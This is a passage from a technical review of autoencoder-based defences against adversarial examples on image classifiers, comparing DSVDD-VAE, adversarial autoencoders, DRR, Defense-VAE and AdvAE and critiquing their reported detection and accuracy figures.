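The classifier, a ResNet-18, trains from scratch on reconstructed images and labels only reconstructions. This lowers accuracy on clean images from 94.4% for an undefended ResNet-18 to 79.5% with DSVDD-VAE and 71.6% with DSVDD-CAE.

All the attacks used PGD with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and 20 steps. The table shows what each attacker optimised and how DSVDD-VAE did with its threshold at the 90th percentile of the training scores. The shares of images correctly labelled and flagged add up to the share of attacks stopped, which Matsumura and colleagues call the defence success rate.

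| Images | What the attacker optimised | Correct label | Flagged | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 79.47% | 9.19% | – |
| Grey-box | Higher classifier loss on the image itself | 68.26% | 11.08% | 79.34% |
| White-box, standard | Higher classifier loss on the reconstruction | 0.18% | 30.10% | 30.28% |
| White-box, adaptive | Higher loss on the reconstruction and a lower detection score | 38.35% | 16.02% | 54.37% |

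Detection contributed almost nothing against the grey-box attack. The detector flagged 11.08% of the attacked images and 9.19% of the clean ones. At the 99th percentile the figures were 1.14% and 0.97%, and DSVDD-CAE flagged attacked images less often than clean ones. This would be expected if the classifier's layers amplify the perturbation but an encoder that the attacker never targeted does not. Nearly all of the 79.34% comes from the reconstruction undoing the perturbation.

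The standard white-box attack does go through the encoder, and the distance to the centres helps somewhat in detecting it. At the stricter threshold, DSVDD-VAE flagged 19.93% of the attacked images and 0.97% of the clean ones. Like the white-box attack on the prediction-matching autoencoder, this one did not account for the detection score. Even so, at the looser threshold, 70% of the attacked images were misclassified and not flagged. The success rate against this attack is 25.59% in the paper's discussion section but 30.28% in its tables and abstract.

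For the adaptive attack, Matsumura and colleagues added the detection score to the objective with a weight $h$. They describe the term as minimising the score, but the published formula is $\mathrm{Sign}(L_{\text{AE+classifier}}) + h \cdot s(x)$, and the plus sign would raise the score in an attack that maximises its objective. The code probably subtracts the term, since the detection rate fell as $h$ increased. It is also unclear whether the attack used only the signs of the loss gradient but kept the magnitude of the score gradient. If it did, the balance between the two goals would be hard to control.

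The adaptive attack was weaker than the standard one, and it worked best at $h = 0$, where it ignores the detector. Matsumura and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off between moving the code towards another class to change the label and keeping it near a centre to avoid an alarm. But to explain the white-box results, they suspect that the ten clusters lie so close together that a small perturbation can move a code into the neighbouring class without raising the score much. If so, the two goals are compatible, and a better search should find images that meet both.

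The 54.37% figure is a poor measure of the system's robustness. An attacker can run both attacks on each image and keep whichever works, so the share of attacks stopped cannot exceed 30.28%. A more careful attacker would keep the 70% that already succeed and try to lower the score of the rest while keeping the label wrong. Part of DSVDD-VAE's advantage over DSVDD-CAE may also disappear under a stronger attack. Matsumura and colleagues attribute the advantage to the random codes disturbing the attacker's gradients, but an attacker can average the gradient over many codes.

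The comparison with other autoencoder defences is mixed. Defense-VAE, which learns to turn attacked images into clean ones, stopped 0.71% of standard white-box attacks. AdMVAE, which hides part of the image and rebuilds it from stored clean features, stopped 37.66% and was also more accurate on clean images, at 86.33%. *Def-VAE* (Li, Wu and Yan, 2025) likewise uses a variational autoencoder's latent code to spot anomalous inputs and recover the right label, but without retraining the classifier.

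As with MagNet, results on particular attacks influenced the design. The 90th percentile was chosen by comparing detection rates on the grey-box, white-box and adaptive attacks.

### Must an attacked input leave the clean region?

All three designs assume that an attacked image ends up outside the region of feature space that clean images occupy, but the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require this. The clean region includes the features of real images from every class, so an attacker who wants a cat labelled as a ship could give it features like those of a real ship and stay inside the region. This works only if a small change in the pixels can move the features far enough. Amplification therefore helps the attacker as well as the detector, because a network that amplifies perturbations lets the attacker move the features further.

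A toy example shows why ordinary attacks still leave the region of clean images. Suppose an image has two features, $u_1$ and $u_2$. In clean images, $u_1$ can be anything from 0 to 10, but $u_2$ always lies between −1 and 1. The classifier labels an image "ship" when $u_1 + 3u_2 > 5$. It can give $u_2$ a large weight because $u_2$ hardly varies in the training data, so the weight does little damage there. From a cat at (0, 0), the shortest route to the boundary ends at (0.5, 1.5) and has length 1.58. This route leaves the clean region because it mostly changes $u_2$, which training left loosely constrained. A detector that checks $u_2$ will catch it. An attacker who knows this can stay in the clean region by crossing the boundary at (2, 1) instead, but that route has length 2.24, about 41% more.

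The layer-wise experiments are consistent with this. For ResNet on CIFAR-10, Wójcik and colleagues found that PGD became easier to detect as it ran for more steps. PGD keeps raising the loss long after the label has changed, and its objective does not keep the features near clean ones. DeepFool and CW, which look for the smallest change that alters the label, were generally harder for the unsupervised detector, even though neither is designed to evade detection. How far an attacked image moves from clean ones seems to depend largely on how far the attack goes beyond what is needed to change the label.

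An attack can change the classifier's label and still keep the features within the range that a feature-based detector accepts. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a second network to check the classifier. The paper optimizes the training examples to get the wrong label from the classifier, cause a mistake by the second network, and produce activations close to those of real images from the target class. It measures closeness on up to 256 activations per class, chosen because they distinguish real members of the class from attacked images. The second network missed 57% of CIFAR-10 attacks by a PGD attacker who targeted it directly, with about 5.6% false positives. Two detectors that relied on the classifier's features did substantially worse when the attacker targeted their scores.

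Scoring a code by its latent norm or its distance to a centre also assumes that the clean region is a ball. *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, found that inputs unlike the training data mostly fall into "holes", empty areas within the latent space of a variational autoencoder, and that adversarial examples behave similarly. A code in a hole can be close to a centre but far from every clean code, so a score that accounted for the holes would leave an attacker less room. *Detection of on-manifold adversarial attacks via latent space transformation* (Al-Fawa'reh, Abu-khalaf and colleagues, 2025) reports that current methods in network intrusion detection often fail against attacks that imitate normal data. Its detector transforms the latent space and looks for changes in entropy, and the paper reports better results than earlier defences on two traffic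 datasets.

Feature-space detection can still be useful if it makes attacks harder. Evading detection at several layers is harder than at one, since the attacker must pass every check within the same limit on pixel changes. The useful measure is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label without being detected, divided by the size of the smallest that changes the label at all. For MagNet, Carlini and Wagner's average distances give a ratio of about 1.4 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The papers on layer-wise autoencoders, DAFAR and DSVDD-AE do not report this ratio.

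## Training with a discriminator and simulated mismatches

An attacked image can have ordinary features and still get the wrong label, so a detector can check whether the image and label match. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Example Detection by Disentangled Representation*, train an autoencoder to do this by giving it clean images with deliberately wrong labels, which stand in for attacks. An early version from May 2021 reported an AUROC above 0.99 against every attack on CIFAR-10, but the final version, from August 2022, reports 0.839 to 0.942. The design closely resembles the original adversarial autoencoder, which introduced the latent discriminator and had a variant whose decoder receives the label separately.

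### The latent discriminator

Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Autoencoders*, wanted an autoencoder that could also generate new images. An ordinary decoder is bad at this because the encoder can scatter its codes across the latent space, leaving gaps where the decoder has learned nothing. They choose a simple prior distribution $p(z)$ and train the encoder until its codes for the training set look like samples from it. Any sample from the prior should then decode to a plausible image.

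Training repeats three updates on each small batch of images:

1. The encoder $E$ and decoder $D$ change to reduce the reconstruction error.
2. The discriminator $d$ receives samples $\tilde{z}_i$ from the prior and codes $E(x_i)$ from the encoder. Its output is the probability that a code came from the prior, and it changes to minimise
$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log d(\tilde{z}_i) + \log\big(1 - d(E(x_i))\big)\big].$$
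3. The discriminator stays fixed while the encoder changes to make its codes pass for samples from the prior. In the form given by *Denoising Adversarial Autoencoders* (2017), it minimises
$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big(1 - d(E(x_i))\big).$$

If the discriminator gives a code a probability of 0.1, that code adds $\log 0.9 \approx -0.11$ to the encoder's loss. If the encoder moves the code to a place where the discriminator gives 0.5, the contribution falls to $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. When the distribution of codes matches the prior exactly, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, and moving a code no longer lowers the loss.

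"Adversarial" refers only to this contest, which involves no attacked images or protected classifier. Makhzani and colleagues tested the model on image generation, clustering and classification with few labels, not on attacks.

A variational autoencoder also pulls its codes towards a prior, but with a penalty that requires a formula for the prior. The discriminator needs only samples, so the prior can have almost any shape. In the 2015 experiments with two-number codes for MNIST, the codes trained with a discriminator filled a Gaussian without visible holes, whereas the variational autoencoder left several small regions empty. This could help detection, since an unusual image whose code lands among those of clean images should decode to a normal-looking image and leave a large reconstruction error. But the discriminator only compares the codes as a group, so it does not force any particular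 attacked image to have an unusual code.

### Reconstruction error and latent likelihood

Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, turned the model into an anomaly detector with two scores. It flags an image if

$$\|x - D(E(x))\| > T_{\mathrm{rec}} \quad \text{or} \quad p(E(x)) < T_{\mathrm{prior}}.$$

The first condition catches images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, and the second catches images whose codes are unlikely under the prior. Beggel and colleagues set $T_{\mathrm{rec}}$ at the 90th percentile of the training errors and $T_{\mathrm{prior}}$ at the 10th percentile of the training likelihoods. The two conditions together should flag between 10% and 20% of normal images, depending on how much they overlap.

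The scores were tested by training on T-shirts from Fashion-MNIST and using pullovers as anomalies. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of normal images that pass, was 0.72 for reconstruction error alone, 0.73 for likelihood alone, and 0.80 for the two combined. At a combined false-positive rate of 10% to 20%, the detector caught 70% to 80% of the pullovers.

With a standard Gaussian prior in two dimensions, the likelihood is

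$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{\|z\|_2^2}{2}\right),$$

so it depends only on how far the code is from the centre. If the codes follow the prior, the least likely 10% are those more than about 2.15 from the centre. The score therefore ranks images exactly as the latent norm does, and the latent norm was no better than chance against DeepFool and CW in one of the layer-wise experiments by Wójcik and colleagues. Beggel and colleagues tested no attacks, and a pullover among T-shirts is a different object, not a slightly altered T-shirt.

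### Why autoencoders reconstruct too much

The usual training loss rewards accurate copying, even when the input is abnormal. To show what happens when a few anomalies get into the training data, Beggel and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on handwritten digits, with 95% zeros as normal images and 5% twos as anomalies. At first it learned mainly from the zeros, because there were so many more of them. As the zeros' errors shrank, so did their gradients, and the twos, which still had large errors, began to dominate the updates. The autoencoder needed more than 4,000 passes through the data to reconstruct the zeros accurately, and by then it reconstructed the twos just as well.

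Stopping earlier preserves some of the difference, but at the cost of worse reconstructions of normal images. A smaller network has the same drawback.

An adversarial example is easier to reconstruct than a two among zeros because it is almost identical to a clean image. The autoencoder can reproduce most of it without having seen any attack, which Zhang and colleagues describe as generalising too strongly.

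Beggel and colleagues' remedy gives each training image $x_i$ a weight $w_i$ and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\|x_i - D(E(x_i))\|^2.$$

Each image's weight starts at 1. An outlier detector then flags images with suspicious codes, sets their weights to 0, and repeats the search after further training. In the last phase, the 20% of flagged images with the largest reconstruction errors get a negative weight, so training makes their reconstructions worse. Restricting this step to the largest errors matters because many of the flagged images are normal.

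The table gives balanced accuracy when 1% of the training images were anomalies. The "new" rows test on classes that were absent from training.

| Normal class | Anomalies in the test | Ordinary autoencoder | Adversarial autoencoder | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Twos | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Zeros | New digits | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| T-shirts | Boots | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
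| T-shirts (boots in training) | New clothing | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| T-shirts | Pullovers | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| T-shirts (pullovers in training) | New clothing | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The difference between the ordinary and the adversarial autoencoder is not due to the discriminator alone, because the ordinary one had a code of 32 numbers and a single threshold, while the adversarial one had a code of two numbers and flagged an image on either of two scores. The last column is more informative because reweighting used the same architecture. Reweighting helped most with pullovers, which look like T-shirts with long sleeves, and hardly improved the detection of new kinds of clothing after training with boots. Training an autoencoder to reconstruct certain images badly mostly helps it detect similar images, so a detector of adversarial examples would need training images that are bad in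 the same way as attacks.

### Giving the decoder a label

One way to get such images is to use the label. In a supervised version of the adversarial autoencoder, Makhzani and colleagues gave the decoder the correct label along with the latent code, so the code only had to store the remaining information, which they call style. On MNIST, when they kept the code fixed and changed the label, the decoder produced different digits in the same handwriting. On photographs of house numbers, the label covered only the central digit, so the code also stored the digits on either side.

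Giving the decoder a label along with the code makes reconstruction error sensitive to wrong labels. If the input is a thin, slanted 3, decoding its code with the label "3" reproduces the digit, but using the label "8" produces a thin, slanted 8, which is a poor reconstruction. An ordinary autoencoder never receives the label, so a wrong label cannot increase its error.

Two other detectors from 2021 use this effect. *MixDefense* (2021) includes a network called ContraNet, which learns from clean images with their labels and reconstructs each new image under the label that the protected classifier predicts. A second network then measures how similar the image and its reconstruction are in content. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) keeps some of the image's pixels and generates the rest one at a time, conditioned on the predicted label $\hat{y}$:

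$$p(z \mid \hat{y}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}, \hat{y}),$$

where $z_i$ is the $i$-th pixel. If the label is wrong, the new pixels should clash with the old ones and make the copy visibly worse.

ContraNet's generator learns from correct pairs and is expected to reconstruct mismatched pairs badly because none appeared in its training data. A similar assumption fails for ordinary autoencoders, which can reconstruct things that were absent from their training data. DRR includes mismatched pairs in training, so it doesn't rely on this assumption.

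### Simulating an attack by changing the label

DRR separates an image into label features and semantic features. The label features represent the class that the protected classifier assigns. The semantic features come from a separate encoder and describe the image's content, which a small perturbation should barely change. The decoder reconstructs the image from both.

DRR trains only on clean images. It reconstructs each image from its semantic features and the correct label features, and also from the same semantic features and the label features of a wrong class. Zhang and colleagues call the reconstructions from wrong labels counterexamples. These reconstructions imitate the result of an attack, a wrong label on an almost unchanged image, but not the attack's method. The training data don't depend on any perturbation measure or search method, so they don't bias DRR toward either FGSM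 or CW, as training on one of those attacks might bias a detector.

The loss changed between versions. The final one combines an $L_1$ reconstruction error with two hinge losses. A hinge loss penalises a distance only while it is on the wrong side of a chosen margin. A simplified loss with one hinge shows the principle:

$$\|x - D(l_y, s)\|_1 + \max\big(0,\; m - \|x - D(l_{y'}, s)\|_1\big).$$

Here $s$ stands for the semantic features of $x$, $l_y$ for the label features of the right class, $l_{y'}$ for those of a wrong class, and $m$ for the margin. The first term pulls the correctly paired reconstruction towards the image. The second pushes the mismatched reconstruction away until it is at least $m$ from the image. In this form the mismatched pair has no target image, so the decoder can return a dog, a blur or noise, provided the result is far enough from the original. The negative weights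 of Beggel and colleagues have a similar effect but no stopping point, so the loss always favours making the chosen reconstructions worse.

The 2021 version is more complicated, with three networks (an encoder, a decoder and a discriminator) and a loss with five weights, one of them for the discriminator. Zhang and colleagues searched for these weights between 0.001 and 1,000,000. The discriminator has the same architecture as the protected classifier except for the last layer, which suggests that it takes images as input, whereas Makhzani and colleagues' discriminator takes latent codes. A discriminator applied to images normally pushes reconstructions to look realistic. The final version drops it, so DRR's idea doesn't depend on a discriminator. Zhang and colleagues also published the work at TrustCom 2022, a computer security conference.

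At test time the detection score is the reconstruction error, computed with whatever label the protected classifier predicts:

$$s_{\mathrm{DRR}}(x) = \|x - D(l_{f(x)}, s)\|.$$

### A cat labelled "dog"

For example, the margin might be 20 and the input a clean photograph of a cat. Early in training, the decoder reconstructs the photograph with an error of 6 from the cat's semantic features and the label "cat", and with an error of 8 from the same features and the label "dog". The hinge term adds 20 − 8 = 12 to the loss. Training changes the networks until the correct pair has an error of, say, 4 and the mismatched pair an error of 20, which makes the hinge term zero.

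An attacker now alters the photograph so that the classifier labels it "dog". The picture still shows a cat, so its semantic features stay close to the original ones. The decoder receives cat features with a dog label, a combination it was trained on, and produces a picture with a reconstruction error near 20. This exceeds the threshold of 10, so the detector raises an alarm. An ordinary autoencoder would have produced much the same cat as before, with a small error.

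DRR can also raise false alarms. If the classifier mistakes a clean image of a cat for a dog, the decoder receives the same mismatched combination as in an attack, so DRR cannot tell the mistake from an attack by the mismatch alone. Flagging the image helps someone who wants to catch wrong labels, but it counts as a false positive when the task is to detect attacks.

### Results in two versions

In their 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues protected VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where it had 86.9% accuracy on clean images, and an eight-layer convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They compared DRR with two groups of autoencoders. Those in the first group reconstruct the image from their own latent code and represent MagNet and the prediction-matching detector. Those in the second reconstruct it from the protected classifier's raw class scores and represent the layer-wise detector. The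 table gives the AUROC of DRR and of the better member of each group.

| Dataset | Attack | From its own code | From class scores | DRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, $L_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.081 | 0.957 | 0.937 |
| MNIST | DeepFool, $L_\infty$ | 0.430 | 0.975 | 0.982 |
| MNIST | CW, $L_2$ | 0.721 | 0.987 | 0.975 |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM, $L_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.630 | 0.920 | 0.919 |
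| Fashion-MNIST | BIM, $L_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.539 | 0.842 | 0.888 |
| Fashion-MNIST | BIM, $L_1$, $\epsilon = 20$ | 0.548 | 0.842 | 0.894 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD, $L_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.542 | 0.856 | 0.900 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD, $L_2$, $\epsilon = 1$ | 0.573 | 0.966 | 0.986 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD, $L_2$, $\epsilon = 2$ | 0.726 | 0.971 | 0.991 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DeepFool, $L_\infty$ | 0.627 | 0.927 | 0.938 |
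| Fashion-MNIST | CW, $L_2$ | 0.507 | 0.906 | 0.913 |

Most of the improvement comes from giving the decoder information about the protected classifier's prediction. Training on mismatches helps much less. On Fashion-MNIST, the class-score autoencoders beat the ordinary ones by 0.24 to 0.40, while DRR improved on the class-score autoencoders by at most 0.052 and did slightly worse than them on FGSM.

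The 0.081 for FGSM on MNIST means that attacked digits usually had *smaller* reconstruction errors than clean ones. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues used a code of only four numbers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which blurs the reconstructions. FGSM makes white strokes a little darker and the black background a little lighter, which can bring a digit closer to its blurred reconstruction.

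All the rival detectors used DRR's encoder and decoder architectures and an added discriminator loss, so none of them is the published design. The MagNet version has a far shorter code on MNIST, the prediction-matching version has an added pixel term, and the layer-wise version reconstructs the image instead of hidden activations. Using one architecture is a fair way to isolate the effect of the features, as Zhang and colleagues intended. They state that their versions do slightly better than the originals, but this is hard to believe of a detector with an AUROC of 0.081.

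On CIFAR-10, the claim of more than 0.99 for every attack needs another explanation besides mismatch. VGG-16 mislabelled 13.1% of the clean test images. If a mislabelled clean image scored like an attacked one, an attacked image would outscore it only half the time, and the AUROC could not exceed

$$0.869 \times 1 + 0.131 \times 0.5 \approx 0.935.$$

An AUROC above 0.99 therefore suggests either that the test left out clean images with wrong labels or that the detector detected something else, such as the perturbation's effect on the semantic features. The paper describes passing all the test examples to the detector, which makes the second explanation more likely.

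The final version's range of 0.839 to 0.942 for CIFAR-10 is easier to explain if the detector looks for mismatches. Because the loss also changed, the difference from the 2021 results does not measure the contribution of the discriminator alone. The final version also reports detection rates at a true-negative rate of 90%, or 10% false positives, which are not directly comparable with the more common rates at 5% false positives. It compares its method with several others, including *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which trains a variational autoencoder $G$ so that the remainder $x - G(x)$ holds the information that determines the class.

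### When a changed label is a poor substitute

A wrong label is easiest to detect when it is obviously unrelated to the image, and *MixDefense* likewise assumes that ContraNet will produce a bad reconstruction in that case. But a cat and a small dog can share a pose, coat colour and background, and a decoder that draws a dog with all three may produce an image fairly close to the original cat. DRR's training can increase the difference between the reconstruction and the original, but only if the semantic features retain enough detail to show that the animal is a cat. If they keep only the pose and colours, the same features could belong to a clean image of a dog, so the decoder has no information showing that "dog" is wrong. Training it to push the reconstruction away from the original would then also worsen its reconstructions of real dogs.

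An untargeted attack often ends in a neighbouring class, even when the attacker doesn't aim for one, whereas random mismatches in training would include many easy pairs, such as a cat labelled "aeroplane". A discriminator that does well on the average mismatch may therefore still do poorly on the pairs that attacks produce most often. Beggel and colleagues' adversarial autoencoder had similar trouble telling pullovers from T-shirts.

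DRR's results on Fashion-MNIST, which has several kinds of similar tops, fit this account only partly. Most of its scores there are lower than on MNIST. But DeepFool moves an image toward the nearest class boundary, so the image should often end up in a similar class, yet DRR detected DeepFool better than BIM or PGD under $L_\infty$. Some BIM and PGD images may have kept their correct label, leaving no mismatch to detect. Results broken down by true and predicted class would separate these explanations.

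Training labels are also less ambiguous than the predictions an attack may cause. A counterexample has the label features of one wrong class, while a low-confidence attack can leave the classifier at 48% cat and 50% dog. If the label features preserve that uncertainty, they lie between the two classes, in a region that neither the correct nor the mismatched training pairs cover. The semantic features in an attack also differ from those in training, because they come from an altered image rather than a clean one.

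Such alterations give a white-box attacker an opening, because one perturbation might change the label and also move the semantic features towards the new class. Zhang and colleagues tested a related attack in 2021, which minimises

$$\alpha\, L_{\mathrm{RE}}(x') - L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x', y)$$

within a limit on the perturbation. $L_{\mathrm{RE}}$ is the reconstruction error, $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ the classifier's loss and $\alpha$ the weight on avoiding detection. As they raised $\alpha$ from 100 to 100,000, the attack fooled the classifier less often. On MNIST, it succeeded on only about 10% of images under $L_1$ and $L_2$ even at $\alpha = 100$. They conclude that DRR resists attackers who know it, unlike the other autoencoder detectors they compared.

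The plots show the classifier's accuracy, not the share of images that both fool the classifier and pass the detector, which is the attacker's goal. The attack also keeps reducing the reconstruction error after it falls below the threshold, which uses up perturbation that could have helped change the label. Zhang and colleagues report that attacks with less weight on the detector are easier to detect, but testing a few fixed values of $\alpha$ does not rule out a better balance for individual images.

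## Training on attacked images from several attack families

DRR's counterexamples imitate the wrong label that an attack produces, but they contain no perturbation. A more direct approach is to run real attacks on the training images and teach an autoencoder to turn the results back into the clean originals. This can repair attacked images well. In 2018, the Defense-VAE autoencoder raised average accuracy on attacked MNIST digits from 7.6% to 94.9%. Much less is known about how well such autoencoders detect attacks, because none of the three main designs has a reported detection rate or AUROC. Only Defense-VAE was trained on several attacks at once.

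### How restoration becomes detection

Training takes a clean image $x$ and runs an attack on it to get $x'$. The autoencoder $R$ then receives the attacked image as its input and the clean image as its target:

$$\min_R\; \mathbb{E}\,\|x - R(x')\|_2^2.$$

Copying the input no longer minimises the loss, because a copy would keep the perturbation. *Classical Autoencoder Distillation of Quantum Adversarial Manipulations* (2025) describes a simple example, an autoencoder that compresses attacked 28 × 28 images to 20 numbers and rebuilds the clean versions for a quantum classifier.

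More than one clean image could have led to the same attacked image. Squared error is smallest when the autoencoder returns the average of these candidates, weighted by their probability:

$$R^*(x') = \mathbb{E}[x \mid x'].$$

The probability that a clean image is the original of an attacked input depends on the attacks used in training. If they are all FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the likely originals differ from the input by 0.3 at almost every pixel. That is a bad guess for a CW image, whose perturbation may be tiny, so the choice of attack families affects what the autoencoder learns to remove.

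One of the two natural detection scores for a restoring autoencoder is the distance between its input and output, $\|x - R(x)\|$. MagNet uses the same score but relies on its autoencoder reconstructing attacked images badly, whereas a restoring autoencoder should remove the perturbation and return the original image. If it does so perfectly, the score equals the size of the perturbation, which is 0 for a clean image. A faint attack therefore adds little to the score, and ordinary reconstruction errors can hide it, as they can with MagNet.

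The other score compares the classifier's predictions on the autoencoder's input and output, like the divergence in Alibi Detect. It can reveal small perturbations, but it also flags clean images whose predicted labels change after restoration.

### Defense-VAE: twelve attacked versions of each image

Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, used a variational autoencoder. They kept its usual loss but gave the encoder the attacked image and asked the decoder for the clean one:

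$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x')}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x')\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate restoration, and the second is the usual penalty on the codes.

They made twelve attacked versions of each training image: four with FGSM, four with randomised FGSM, which takes a random step first, and four with CW under $L_2$. Both kinds of FGSM used $\epsilon$ = 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. The CW versions differed only in the learning rate of the search, which ranged from 6 to 12. FGSM and its randomised version are closely related, so the twelve versions cover two attack families rather than three.

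The protected classifier can stay unchanged, but Li and Ji also tried retraining it on the restored images and fine-tuning it together with the autoencoder. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three attacks and several classifiers. CelebA contains photographs of faces, which the classifiers label as male or female.

| Dataset | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Defense-VAE | Classifier retrained | Both fine-tuned |
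|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% | 7.6% | 94.9% | 96.1% | 97.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.1% | 10.3% | 79.2% | 84.5% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 95.2% | 5.3% | 91.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 5.4% | 44.3% | 48.8% | 50.4% |

Li and Ji's claim that Defense-VAE recovers almost all of the lost accuracy is fair for the first three datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the method recovers just over half. The attacks were very strong for colour photographs, since $\epsilon = 0.3$ is about 76 brightness levels out of 255. Matsumura and colleagues retested Defense-VAE on CIFAR-10 in 2026 with PGD at 8/255 and measured 65.9% accuracy in the grey-box setting. It reached only 67.5% on clean images, so most of the remaining loss came from the restoration itself.

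Li and Ji's main attacks are grey-box attacks on the defence because they target only the classifier, though the paper calls them "white-box". Li and Ji measured accuracy after restoration and did not compute a detection score.

On Fashion-MNIST, the fine-tuned system was more accurate on attacked images than the original classifier was on clean ones. This is partly because one of the four classifiers started at only 71.6% accuracy and benefited from the extra training. FGSM also computes its perturbation from an image's label, so the perturbation can contain information about the label, and the network may have learned to use that information. Accuracy on restored clean images would help separate the two explanations, but Li and Ji don't report it.

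A well-tuned CW attack should fool an undefended classifier on nearly every image, but accuracy on Fashion-MNIST stayed between 8% and 19%. The very high learning rates probably caused this, because large steps can overshoot the small perturbations that CW is meant to find. An autoencoder trained on these images may do less well against a well-tuned CW attack.

Another experiment suggests that the autoencoder partly learned the patterns of its training attacks. Li and Ji trained a substitute classifier, used FGSM on it to generate adversarial images, and tested those images against the protected classifier. On Fashion-MNIST, this attack was weaker than direct FGSM, reducing the undefended classifiers' accuracy to 26.5% rather than 10.6%. Yet accuracy after restoration was also lower, at 76.8% rather than 82.2%. The autoencoder had not trained on these perturbations, which came from a different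 network's gradients.

### AdvAE: training for the right label

Restored pixels matter only if the classifier then gives the right label. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, therefore trained their autoencoder, AdvAE, on the classification loss. The classifier's weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and the autoencoder $R$ minimises

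$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(\theta;\, R(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(R(x),\, x\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label $y$, $S$ the set of allowed perturbations, and $D$ a measure of the difference between a clean image and its reconstruction. Only the second term compares images, and only for clean inputs. For an attacked image, the target is the label, so the output can be any picture that the classifier labels correctly. Li and colleagues added the second term because training on the first alone can reduce accuracy on clean images. They used $\lambda = 1$ on CIFAR-10, but set it to 0 on MNIST, where the term was unnecessary.

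The only training attack was PGD under $L_\infty$, run against the autoencoder and classifier together and repeated throughout training. On MNIST, it used 40 steps of 0.01 with a perturbation limit of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, the paper lists ten steps of 1/255 and a limit of 1/255. That limit is probably a misprint, because the first step would reach it and the FGSM tests used 8/255.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, grey-box | MNIST, white-box | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, grey-box | CIFAR-10, white-box |
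|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 41.1% | 96.5% | 96.9% | 22.6% | 63.1% | 50.8% |
| PGD | 1.6% | 97.1% | 94.8% | 10.4% | 62.8% | 43.6% |
| CW, $L_2$ | 0.0% | 96.6% | 82.7% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 0.2% |

AdvAE lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.6% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 89.2% to 63.5% on CIFAR-10. It removed nearly all of the effect of the grey-box attacks on both datasets, since accuracy on attacked images was within about three points of accuracy on clean ones. The large loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from the damage AdvAE did to clean images, which its architecture was meant to limit. It has direct connections from encoder layers to decoder layers, so fine detail does not have to pass through a short code.

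The AdvAE paper measured accuracy, not detection, but its figures suggest that a detector that flags every image whose label changes after restoration would work well on MNIST's handwritten digits and poorly on CIFAR-10's small photographs. In the grey-box CW test on MNIST, all the labels were wrong before restoration and 96.6% were right afterwards, so the detector would flag at least 96.6% of the attacks. It would also flag between 0.5% and 1.3% of clean digits, depending on how much the mistakes before and after restoration overlap. On CIFAR-10, it would be guaranteed to catch only 62.7% of the CW images and would flag between 26% and 47% of the clean ones.

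The near-zero result against white-box CW on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence of poor robustness than it appears. CW had no limit on perturbation size, so a successful search should eventually fool any classifier. A hardened classifier from the same experiment also scored 0.0%. Perturbation size would have been a better measure of robustness here, but the paper does not report it.

An operator can also use AdvAE with another classifier without retraining it. Under white-box PGD, an autoencoder trained with one MNIST network gave three other convolutional networks between 88.2% and 90.9% accuracy, but a network without convolutional layers reached only 71.8%. Training the autoencoder on the summed losses of three convolutional networks raised the non-convolutional network's accuracy to 85.4%. Mixing classifiers in training thus made the autoencoder more widely useful, which is also the hope behind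 mixing attack families.

### The Lancaster design: attacked images without clean partners

Defense-VAE needs a clean partner for every attacked image, and AdvAE needs a correct label. A two-stage design from Lancaster University in 2024 needs neither. Li, Angelov and Suri, in *Rethinking Self-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Adversarial Sample Recovery*, first train a variational autoencoder on clean images, with encoder $E_C$ and decoder $D_C$, to minimise

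$$\|x - D_C(E_C(x))\|_2^2 + 0.001\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

They then freeze it and train a second autoencoder, $E_A$ and $D_A$, on attacked images of different scenes. Each attacked image $x_A$ goes around a loop:

$$z_A = E_A(x_A), \qquad \tilde{x} = D_C(z_A), \qquad \hat{z}_A = E_C(\tilde{x}), \qquad \hat{x}_A = D_A(\hat{z}_A).$$

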